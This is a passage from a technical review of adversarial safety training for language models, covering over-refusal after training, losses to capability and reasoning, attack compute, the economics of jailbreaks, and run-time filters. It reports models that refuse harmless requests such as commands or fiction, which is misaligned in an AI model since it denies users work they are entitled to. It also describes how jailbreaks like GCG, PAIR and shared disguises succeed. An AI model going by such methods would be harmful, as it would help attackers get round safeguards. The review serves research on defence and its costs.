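Chatbot software wraps each message in markers, called the chat template or chat format, that show where the user's turn begins and ends. Safety tests normally include these markers, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, give the model the bare question. A model can therefore learn to refuse almost everything in the chat format and still score well on these benchmarks. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this difference in testing is unrealistic, since no product turns the format on or off depending on whether the user means harm.

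R2D2 is the clearest case of a measured capability loss that depends on whether the test uses the chat format. Without the format, the R2D2 version of Zephyr 7B scored 56.1% on MMLU and the original model scored 56.2%. When *MIXAT* repeated the test with the format, R2D2 scored 47.8% and the original 55.6%, so the measured loss grew from 0.1 points to 7.8.

The problem was even clearer with plain requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story or instructions for baking a chocolate cake, in the style of HarmBench's harmful requests. R2D2 answered 17 of them. In *MIXAT*'s tests, it answered 12, while the original Zephyr answered all 40.

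R2D2 had partly learned to refuse commands, because HarmBench's requests are mostly commands that begin with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". It would refuse to tell a story when ordered to but agree when asked politely. Polite wording also got harmful requests through 12.5% of the time. This sensitivity to wording also helps explain R2D2's respectable score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that does use the chat format but is worded less like HarmBench.

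CAT has a milder version of the same fault. Xhonneux and colleagues counted how many of 5,700 MMLU questions each model refused with the chat format on. The original models refused none. R2D2 refused 308 (5.4%), the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 (3.8%), and the other CAT models refused 20 or fewer. On Zephyr, CAT looks far better than R2D2 at answering simple commands but only somewhat better at answering exam questions.

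Correcting the format doesn't always make adversarial training look worse. Adding the chat format lowered the original Llama 3 8B's MMLU score from 60.8% to 57.6%, below the scores of the CAT (59.9%) and MixAT (59.3%) versions in the same format.

### Small changes in MMLU, large changes in compliance

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, for instance because they use a violent word in an innocent sense, as in killing a computer process. *MIXAT* gives the share that each model answered, along with the 40 plain requests, MMLU without the chat format, and MT-Bench on a scale of 100:

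| Model | Version | XSTest answered (%) | Plain requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | original | 98.8 | 100 | 56.2 | 61.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 33.6 | 30 | 56.1 | 50.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT, released model | 50.8 | 97.5 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | latent, penalty for drift | 93.2 | 95 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | latent, ordinary answers | 38.4 | 45 | 22.9 | 54.4 |
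| Zephyr 7B | paraphrases only | 94.0 | 97.5 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 74.0 | 97.5 | 55.8 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | original | 98.0 | 100 | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 48.4 | 65 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | latent, released model | 63.6 | 100 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 40.0 | 85 | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | original | 99.2 | 100 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 52.4 | 92.5 | 76.5 | 71.8 |
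| Qwen2.5 14B | latent, penalty for drift | 78.8 | 95 | 72.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | paraphrases only | 71.6 | 95 | 77.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 40.4 | 90 | 75.6 | 62.3 |

MixAT lowered Llama 3's MMLU score by less than two points but its compliance on XSTest by 58 points. Judged by MMLU alone, the training would seem to have done almost no harm. Zephyr's 74% compliance after MixAT is unusually high, since Llama 3 and both sizes of Qwen tested complied with only 40% to 48% of requests.

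The 74% depends partly on chance. When the researchers trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed, the models answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest. All three were equally robust, with at least one attack succeeding on 12.5% of requests. A developer could therefore train several copies at about $11 each and keep the one that refuses least. Differences of 10 or 20 points between methods in the XSTest column don't mean much unless they recur on other models.

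Measured compliance also depends on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that latent training lowered Llama 3's MMLU score from 0.638 to 0.613 and its compliance with harmless requests from 100% to 99.8%. Their released model, however, answered only 63.6% of the prompts in XSTest. Their own harmless requests, which GPT-4 wrote in the style of their harmful ones, were evidently easier to tell apart from harmful requests than the XSTest prompts were. Their R2D2 version of Llama 2 also answered 93.8% of the GPT-4 requests, so R2D2's poor results on Zephyr may be partly due to that particular training run as well as to the method.

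Adversarial training can lower the quality of longer answers, which MT-Bench measures but MMLU and refusal counts do not. Training with MixAT lowered Qwen2.5 14B's MT-Bench score from 85.3 to 62.3, about the score of the original Zephyr, a model half its size.

Training against a learned attacker has similar side effects. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on attacks that a second model had discovered by reinforcement learning. The defended model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It also refused more of the requests in XSTest, mostly ones that involved fiction or role-play. Jailbreaks often disguise a harmful request as fiction, so training on them probably made fiction a cue for refusal, much as R2D2's training did with commands.

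### What reduces the loss

The most common remedy is to mix in ordinary conversations, as CAT does. Even then, Xhonneux and colleagues found that models tended to stop answering harmless requests unless a cut-off limited the away loss. Fu and Wang used looser thresholds than Xhonneux and colleagues to preserve more of the models' usefulness.

Training on ordinary conversations can also reduce capability, because the model learns to imitate the answers in them. The *MIXAT* results for Qwen2.5 14B suggest that this effect is large. Training on paraphrases without continuous attacks lowered MT-Bench by 13.5 points, the same drop as with CAT, so the continuous attacks can't explain most of CAT's loss. A likelier cause is the fine-tuning that both methods share, which includes training on UltraChat, a set of conversations written by an older, weaker chatbot.

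A penalty for drifting from the original model avoids this problem, since it doesn't tell the model what a good answer looks like. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for the next token $t$ after a harmless text $x$:

$$D=\sum_t p_{\theta_0}(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(t\mid x)}{p_\theta(t\mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero if training has changed nothing. If the original model $\theta_0$ began a helpful answer with a probability of 99% and a refusal with 1%, and training has made the two equally likely, the penalty is about 0.64. In *MIXAT*, latent training with the penalty kept Qwen's MT-Bench score within three points of the original. But on Zephyr the penalized version also gained little robustness, so some of its helpfulness may be due to weaker training.

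Markasserithodi and colleagues relied partly on low-rank adapters to preserve helpfulness, reasoning that the original weights stay frozen. The drop of almost two points on MT-Bench suggests that frozen weights give little protection, because an adapter can still change any answer. They left harmless prompts out of the first stage of training, but in the second they used one harmless example for every harmful one, which they considered critical for avoiding over-refusal.

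The most direct way to reduce refusals of harmless requests is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to judge whether a request was malicious before answering it. Without the look-alikes, a 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless requests across three test sets. Adding them, and rewarding the model for recognizing and answering them, cut this to 22.3%, while average safety fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. On XSTest, refusals fell from 42% to 10%.

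This seems a good trade-off, although the original model refused only 4.7%. The remedy also worked unevenly. The trained model still refused 39% of test prompts from FalseReject, the collection that supplied the look-alikes for training.

The starting point of the attack may matter too. When the *MIXAT* researchers started all of the continuous attacks from paraphrases, instead of the usual half, Zephyr answered 93.6% of XSTest and at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests. When they started all of them from plain requests, the figures were 45.6% and 75%. XSTest consists of short, plain questions, so the regions that the attacks search around plain harmful requests may lie closer to them. These are single runs, and results at the settings in between varied erratically, from 41.2% to 86.4%. The comparison is worth repeating on other models, because if the result holds, developers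 could avoid much of the over-refusal without making training more expensive. However, the all-paraphrase version gave harmful answers to 7.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with none at the default setting.

### Safety training's cost to reasoning models

Most of these experiments used models that answer directly. Reasoning models first write out a long series of intermediate steps, and safety training can disrupt this. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 32B, and fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests, going through them five times. In one version, every request came with the same kind of short reasoning and an immediate refusal. In the other, which drew on a dataset called SafeChain, the model saw long reasoning about safety before the answer. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level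 science, and safety on 1,000 new harmful requests:

| Version | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals made the model safe but erased all its gains from reasoning training. The training took 10 minutes on eight processors, so the lost capability mattered far more than the computing. Two other reasoning models with the same base lost about 15 points each on the science questions.

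Huang and colleagues went too far in concluding that the trade-off seems unavoidable. Their training data contained no ordinary questions to protect the model's abilities, although adversarial training researchers had used such data since R2D2. With only short thoughts to imitate, the model may have learned to think briefly about everything. The experiment is best read as a measure of how much careless safety training can damage a model's abilities. It also involved no attacks, so it doesn't show what an inner loop would add.

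Later researchers have removed much of the loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that training only low-rank adapters makes a model about as safe as full fine-tuning does and keeps its reasoning close to the original level. Even rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, were enough. CAT and MixAT already use adapters, which may be one reason their MMLU losses are small.

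In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) attributed the loss of reasoning ability after safety training to training data written by other models. Before fine-tuning s1.1-7B, they had it restate the safety reasoning and refusals in its own words, but kept the original text where the restatement rambled or turned into commentary on the task. Plain training on direct refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the restated version cut it to 48.7%. The share of safe answers was 99.5% with the original wording and 96.3% with the restated version.

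The explanation is plausible, but the gain may also come from replacing the fixed short thoughts with more varied ones, which restating does too. On STAR-1, a dataset that already contained careful reasoning, restating raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that 10 examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that some developers lose capability by training longer than they need to.

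Sun and colleagues changed the training step itself. At each step they compute one gradient from safety data, $g_s$, and another from reasoning problems, $g_r$. If the two point in conflicting directions, so that their inner product is negative, a step toward safety would damage reasoning. They therefore remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

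For example, if $g_s=(1,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,1)$, the inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is $(1,0)$, which keeps only the component of the safety gradient that doesn't affect reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected safety step can't harm reasoning to first order, so any harm shrinks with the square of the step size. The guarantee covers only the kinds of reasoning problem in the training data.

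In their tests, average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning for safety lowered the smaller model's average to 61.8%. The correction was only partly responsible for preserving capability, because without it the smaller model lost a further 2.5 points on a mathematics test and 1.2 on a coding test. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

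*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a slight loss even after such remedies. That still seems about right, though a loss of about a point is hard to distinguish from noise on tests of this size. The remedies also take work. Sun and colleagues needed a reasoning dataset, a set of look-alikes and a commercial model to grade the answers.

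### Which loss matters to a seller

Lost capability and refused harmless requests affect different customers. MixAT lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by 1.7 points, so if customers asked only exam questions, about one answer in 60 would go from right to wrong. It lowered the score on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, by 58 points, but few ordinary requests sound dangerous. If 1% of them do, the training adds about one refusal per 170 requests. If the customers are nurses, security engineers or crime novelists, and 30% of their requests sound dangerous, it adds about one refusal per six requests.

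These shares are only illustrations, but they show why an average refusal rate predicts lost sales poorly. For a general chatbot, the two losses are within a factor of three of each other. Refusals are probably still worse for business, because a customer notices every one, gets nothing for the money, and is refused again when the same subject comes up, while few users would notice a drop of a point or two on MMLU. A seller whose customers choose models from published rankings might reasonably care more about the benchmark, and a seller of reasoning models could not accept a loss close to the 31 points lost to direct refusals.

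The drop in MT-Bench scores may be the most serious loss, since it affects people who never ask about anything dangerous. A company that had paid to train a model of Qwen's size would have little reason to sell one that converses like Zephyr. But if the drop comes mostly from outdated training conversations, it is also among the easier losses to fix, since a large developer would have better conversations to train on.

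## The cost set against building the model and against attacking it

Lost capability and unnecessary refusals can drive customers away. The price of computing is a weaker deterrent to adversarial training, at least for a company that pretrains its own models, because adversarial training uses a very small fraction of the computing that pretraining does. Computing matters more in the contest with attackers, who can also buy more of it.

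### A share of pretraining

The comparison below is an original estimate, not a published figure. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model's documentation page, puts the pretraining data at about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(15\times10^{12})=7.2\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}.$$

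These estimates for adversarial training assume a model with 7 billion parameters, 500 tokens per pass, and Xhonneux and colleagues' pass counts. A forward pass then takes 7 trillion operations and a backward pass 14 trillion. R2D2's 165.6 million passes, nearly all of them forward, take about $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations, or 0.16% of pretraining compute. CAT's 234,000 passes take about $2.5\times10^{18}$ operations, or 0.00034%.

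If a developer pretrains and adversarially trains the same model, its size cancels out:

$$\text{share}=\frac{(2F+4B)\,L}{6\,T}.$$

Here $F$ and $B$ are the numbers of forward and backward passes, $L$ is the number of tokens per pass, and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. A larger model therefore doesn't raise the share unless it needs more passes or longer ones. In the table, each row after the first changes one assumption:

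| Assumption | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 500 tokens per pass, 15 trillion pretraining tokens | 0.19% | 0.0004% |
| 100 tokens per pass | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| 1.8 trillion pretraining tokens | 1.5% | 0.003% |
| Ten runs, one for each version of the model | 1.9% | 0.004% |
| 100 runs to find good settings | 19% | 0.04% |
| 100,000 tokens per pass | 37% | 0.08% |

The pretraining figure of $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations looks sound. Meta lists 1.46 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which implies 137 trillion operations per second on each, about 14% of the maximum speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on a similar processor, so the figure is, if anything, low. The share depends heavily on the amount of pretraining data. Llama 2 had only 1.8 trillion pretraining tokens, according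 to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and for a model like that the share would be about eight times as high.

The assumption of 500 tokens per pass is too high. Xhonneux and colleagues timed R2D2 at 1,568 seconds per update on one A100. At that rate, 2,000 updates could total $1.2\times10^{21}$ operations only if the A100 ran faster than its maximum of 312 trillion operations per second. CAT would have required three times that maximum. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured averages of about 80 to 120 tokens for the text GCG works on, which lowers the R2D2 estimate to about 0.04%.

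The number of passes is also somewhat high. R2D2's original, shorter run comes to 0.01% of pretraining even at 500 tokens per pass. Its 128 GPU-hours, on a slower processor, are 0.009% of Meta's 1.46 million. He and colleagues count half as much compute for the backward passes in an attack, because those passes can skip the gradients for the model's weights. That would lower CAT's share by a third and barely change R2D2's.

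He and colleagues nevertheless call the cost of adversarial training "prohibitive at modern scales". That would be reasonable for a developer who ran attacks throughout pretraining, since ten attack steps per update would make pretraining 11 times as expensive. It would also be reasonable for a university group that downloads its models and never pays for pretraining. But it seems plainly wrong for a company that fine-tunes its own model on a few thousand attacked examples.

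### What the estimate leaves out

Developers rarely get a method right the first time, so the final training run is only part of what they spend on computing. Denain and Wu, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over similar periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. If adversarial training follows the same pattern, its full computing cost is four to ten times that of the final run. But pretraining has the same overhead, so the cost of adversarial training relative to pretraining might not change much.

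Repetition matters more, because one pretrained model can have many fine-tuned versions and later training can undo earlier safety training. A careful developer would therefore repeat the adversarial training, or at least the tests, for each version. Ten runs of R2D2 still take under 2% of the compute used for pretraining. A hundred runs take 19%, which is a serious amount, and methods that need less compute make the most difference at this scale. A hundred runs of CAT take 0.04%.

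For small models, engineering and evaluation probably cost more than computing. An engineer paid $100 an hour would cost about $16,000 for a month's work, while *MIXAT* estimates that a single run costs $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT. Testing one small model thoroughly with GCG can cost over $200.

Long conversations could make training against text attacks take a large share of pretraining computation. A model working as an agent may read 100,000 tokens of web pages, files and earlier steps before it acts. At that length, R2D2's passes would take 37% of pretraining computation, and more once the part that grows with the length of the text is included. An attack string at the end of the text would require much less computation, because the program can process everything before it once and reuse the result. This isn't possible when the attack is an instruction hidden in the first document the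 agent reads. CAT's share would stay below 0.1% wherever the attack appears, though nobody has shown that its robustness carries over to such conversations.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns frontier models. MixAT's developers tested it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its published findings, took about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, nearly 700 times the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the formula above, the share stays the same if the number of passes does, but only experiments can show how many passes a larger model needs.

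### Size, attack compute and defense compute

The best public data on that question come from classifiers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied two families of models: Pythia, research models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognizing spam and judging which of two answers is less harmful. They did the same with Qwen models for four of the tasks, and tested Qwen chat models with up to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests. Classifiers allowed a fair comparison across sizes because even the smallest models could do most of the tasks.

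The researchers used three attacks that each add a string of tokens to the prompt. One was GCG. Another, BEAST, builds its string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. The third tries random tokens until a string works.

Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference in comparing the lengths of two words. The Qwen chat models became steadily more robust with size, which Howe and colleagues attribute to their safety training.

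More compute helped attackers smoothly. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b.$$

When $\rho$ is small, $\rho\approx10^{b}\kappa^{a}$. With $a=1$, doubling the compute doubles the success rate, and with $a=0.5$, the attacker needs four times the compute to double it. The success rate on this line keeps rising toward 100% as compute grows, so a low rate at one level of compute doesn't guarantee a low rate at a higher level.

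Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. Each round added 200 new attacks to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more computing that they used more in total.

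Robustness to GCG carried over to BEAST. When the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string placed at the beginning. Size seems to help a model generalize from the attacks it was trained on, but only to similar attacks.

To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much compute GCG needed for a 2% success rate as they spent more on adversarial training. Roughly, the attacker's compute $A$ grew with the defender's compute $D$ as

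$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to make the attacker use twice as much. $s$ was below 1 at every model size, so attackers gained more from added compute. But the curves for larger models were more favorable to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could win in the long run if that trend continues. They add that training on attacks on the model's internal activations, which take less compute, might raise $s$.

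Even when the exponent is below 1, a successful attack can take as much compute as the defense. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%. That attack used 0.0001% of pretraining compute per example, so an attacker would then need at least ten attempts per success on average, which would use at least as much compute as the whole defense. Each attacker working alone would also have to spend this compute, whereas the defender trains the model only once.

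Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the Pythia data to find how the cost of defense grows with model size. The analysis, registered in advance, fits the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate to 10% or less without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy:

$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}.$$

All Pythia models had the same amount of pretraining data, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$. An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 means that defense compute is a shrinking share of pretraining compute as models grow. For spam, Canale estimates $\alpha=0.60$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The share fell from about 0.3% at 7.6 million parameters to about 0.03% at 2.6 billion. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

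This suggests that safety costs may not grow faster than models, but the training recipe changed with size. The smallest models were trained for up to 60 rounds against slowly strengthening attacks and the largest for as few as 5, which probably makes $\alpha$ look lower than it is. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. Canale also found that exponents can rise at larger sizes. In a separate experiment on correcting false answers, the exponent was −0.05 across Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but 0.63 for those with 7 billion or more.

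The choice of attack used in training can matter more than the amount spent. Models trained only against random tokens never reached the 10% target against GCG, whatever their size. GCG's lowest success rates against them were between 15% and 35%.

### Counting the operations needed to break a model

A success rate treats a model that gives in at once and a model that gives in on the tenth attempt as equally unsafe, provided the test allows ten attempts. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the operations an attack takes. For a limit of $\lambda$ attempts, let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests that succeed and $\bar C(\lambda)$ the average number of operations spent per request, stopping at the first success. Their main measure is

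$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\},$$

the average compute at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. The count covers the target model, any second model that writes prompts, and the judge.

They tested GCG, PAIR and a set of eight ready-made disguises from *Jailbroken*, with up to ten attempts or search steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests. The table gives $C_{50}$ in trillions of operations:

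| Model | GCG | PAIR | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training as well | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning as well | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
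| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

"Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few. The *MIXAT* researchers ran GCG for 500.

Tulu 3's developers released the model after each stage of training, so its robustness can be compared across stages. It was hardest to break after the first stage of fine-tuning. The later stages raised the success rate of the ready-made disguises after ten attempts from 50% to 67% and then 90%. A developer who pays for robustness early can evidently lose it by release, which is a good reason to budget for repeated training and testing.

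GCG needed about 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, which makes every pass proportionally more expensive to compute, rather than from greater resistance. The compute needed for the disguises rose only 2.8-fold, but much of that contrast probably comes from including the judge in the total. The judge is the same size in every test and accounts for most of the compute when an attack on a small model uses little, so the total can't grow much as the target grows. The success rates are clearer evidence that size helps little against the disguises. After ten attempts, the disguises worked on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% to the largest, while GCG's rate fell from 99% to 73%.

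The absolute totals are also less reliable than comparisons between models under the same attack. By the paper's formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters that processes about 2,000 tokens uses 32 trillion operations per attempt, more than the reported total for many of the successful attacks.

Extra safety training made PAIR less successful against Qwen3 4B (75% after ten attempts, down from 98%) but GCG more successful (67%, up from 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language and nothing like GCG's strings. Protection also varied by subject: with the ready-made disguises, getting harassment from the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute as getting help with cybercrime. The researchers suggest that safety datasets cover some harms far more thoroughly than others. A high average across subjects therefore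 doesn't show that the model resists cybercrime requests as well as it resists harassment requests.

### Making an attack cost more than it is worth

Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the effort an adversary must spend to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose the same standard for language models: the defender doesn't need perfect robustness, only enough to make attacks too expensive for realistic adversaries. If an attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a success is worth $V$ to the attacker, the attacker loses money on average when

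$$\frac{C}{p}>V.$$

This is a sensible goal, and under it partial robustness has a value that a strict at-least-one rate hides. Cutting $p$ from 50% to 5% multiplies the attacker's expected cost by ten, which should matter most to attackers who need a new attack for each of thousands of requests.

Current models are far from meeting the standard through compute alone. The GCG tests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, which is at most about three minutes each, or under eight cents at $1.50 an hour. Even the 20-minute GCG attack that made R2D2 necessary costs only 50 cents. Most harmful answers that people deliberately seek are worth more than that to them, so making these attacks 100 times as expensive would deter only some people.

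The relevant attack is also the one that works with the least compute. Ten steps of GCG never succeeded on half the requests to Qwen3 4B, but the ready-made disguises did with 21 trillion operations. Attackers may know methods that need less compute than any in the test, which included none designed around a particular defense. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed 12 recent defenses more than 90% of the time with attacks adapted to each. An attacker can also save compute by running the search on a small model and using the result on a larger one. GCG strings transferred this way succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and more search did not raise the rate much.

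Sharing jailbreaks undermines the standard most. If $n$ people use the same jailbreak, each one's share of the cost of finding it is $C/(pn)$. A jailbreak that takes $10,000 of skilled work to find costs $1 per person when 10,000 people share it, and making it ten times as expensive to find raises that to $10. Anyone can now use the ready-made disguises that Wei and colleagues described in 2023 without paying to discover them, and they still worked on 86% of requests to Qwen3 4B, a model from 2025.

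A developer can limit the damage by finding a shared jailbreak and training the model to refuse it, which takes little compute for a small model. The attacker then has only until the repair to benefit from the work put into the jailbreak. This works only for models the developer runs itself, because people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the old version.

The standard fails when $V$ is very large. A group trying to build a weapon might pay far more for one answer than adversarial training could plausibly make it cost. The harm to others can also greatly exceed the answer's value to the attacker, so a price that deters most attackers may still leave most of the danger.

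## Run-time filters as the alternative expense

A developer can also defend a model with a run-time filter, which uses compute on every request. When Anthropic published its filters in January 2025, they added almost a quarter to the compute needed to run a model. A year later, the company had reduced the increase to about 1%.

### One payment or one per exchange

An exchange here means a prompt and its answer. Suppose adversarial training costs $T$ for one version of a model, an exchange costs $s$ to serve, and a filter adds a fraction $r$ to that cost. Training becomes the cheaper defense after

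$$n^*=\frac{T}{r\,s}$$

exchanges. In arithmetic operations, this comes to

$$n^*=\frac{(F+2B)\,L}{r\,t},$$

where $F$, $B$ and $L$ are the pass counts and pass length from the comparison with pretraining, and $t$ is the number of tokens per exchange. The model's size cancels out again.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot service and found that they averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The table uses these averages and 500 tokens per training pass. The row for a $1 million program is based on assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the average exchange costs 6.7 cents.

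| What the developer pays once | Break-even with a filter that adds 23.7% | Break-even with a filter that adds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One CAT run | 37,000 exchanges | 880,000 exchanges |
| 100 CAT runs | 3.7 million | 88 million |
| One R2D2 run | 18 million | 420 million |
| $1 million of staff time, testing and compute | 63 million | 1.5 billion |

A service with 10 million exchanges a day would recover the compute cost of a CAT run in about two hours, even compared with the cheaper filter. Recovering $1 million would take five months, and by then the developer may have released a new model and have to pay again. On compute alone, training is clearly cheaper for any popular model. But the formula relies on two doubtful assumptions, that the defenses protect equally well and that they have no other costs.

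### Anthropic's first filters

Constitutional Classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a plain-language list of subjects the filter should block or allow. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write requests and answers on both kinds of subject. They translated and reworded these examples, applied known jailbreaks to them, and had a model generate further attacks. This resembles adversarial training, but it trains the filter on the attacks and leaves the chatbot unchanged, so it can't damage the chatbot's abilities. Sharma and colleagues had also tried fine-tuning on successful attacks to remove the harmful behavior, but the results did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

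The system has two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. The second updates its estimate of harm after every token the model generates and can stop the answer partway through.

The researchers tested two versions, and the best-known results come from different ones. For the first, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The second version used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and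 raised the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

The 23.7% comes from token prices. Together, the two classifiers read each exchange once. At $0.80 per million tokens, that adds 1.6 cents to the 6.7 cents the exchange costs, which gives almost exactly the published figure. The 0.38% refusal figure is less precise because it represents only 19 of the 5,000 test conversations. It also covers only chemical weapons. A similar system whose constitution instead covered the prototype's subjects refused about 1.74% of traffic.

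### From 24% to about 1%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that the extra compute and refusals made the first system less practical to deploy. Their redesign went through three stages, and the first made the filter use more compute.

The original classifiers judged the prompt and the answer separately, and testers had found attacks in which neither looked harmful by itself. The researchers replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute because a Haiku-sized model, rather than a smaller one, now read the answers.

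They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The first classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the second, in an arrangement called a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the fraction of harmless exchanges that reaches the second. The first stage can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm there leads to a second check and not to a refusal. In the redesign, it cost about a third as much as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of this saving didn't come from the cascade. A newer second-stage model and more efficient software gave a threefold reduction by themselves, which leaves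 a factor of about 1.8 for splitting the work.

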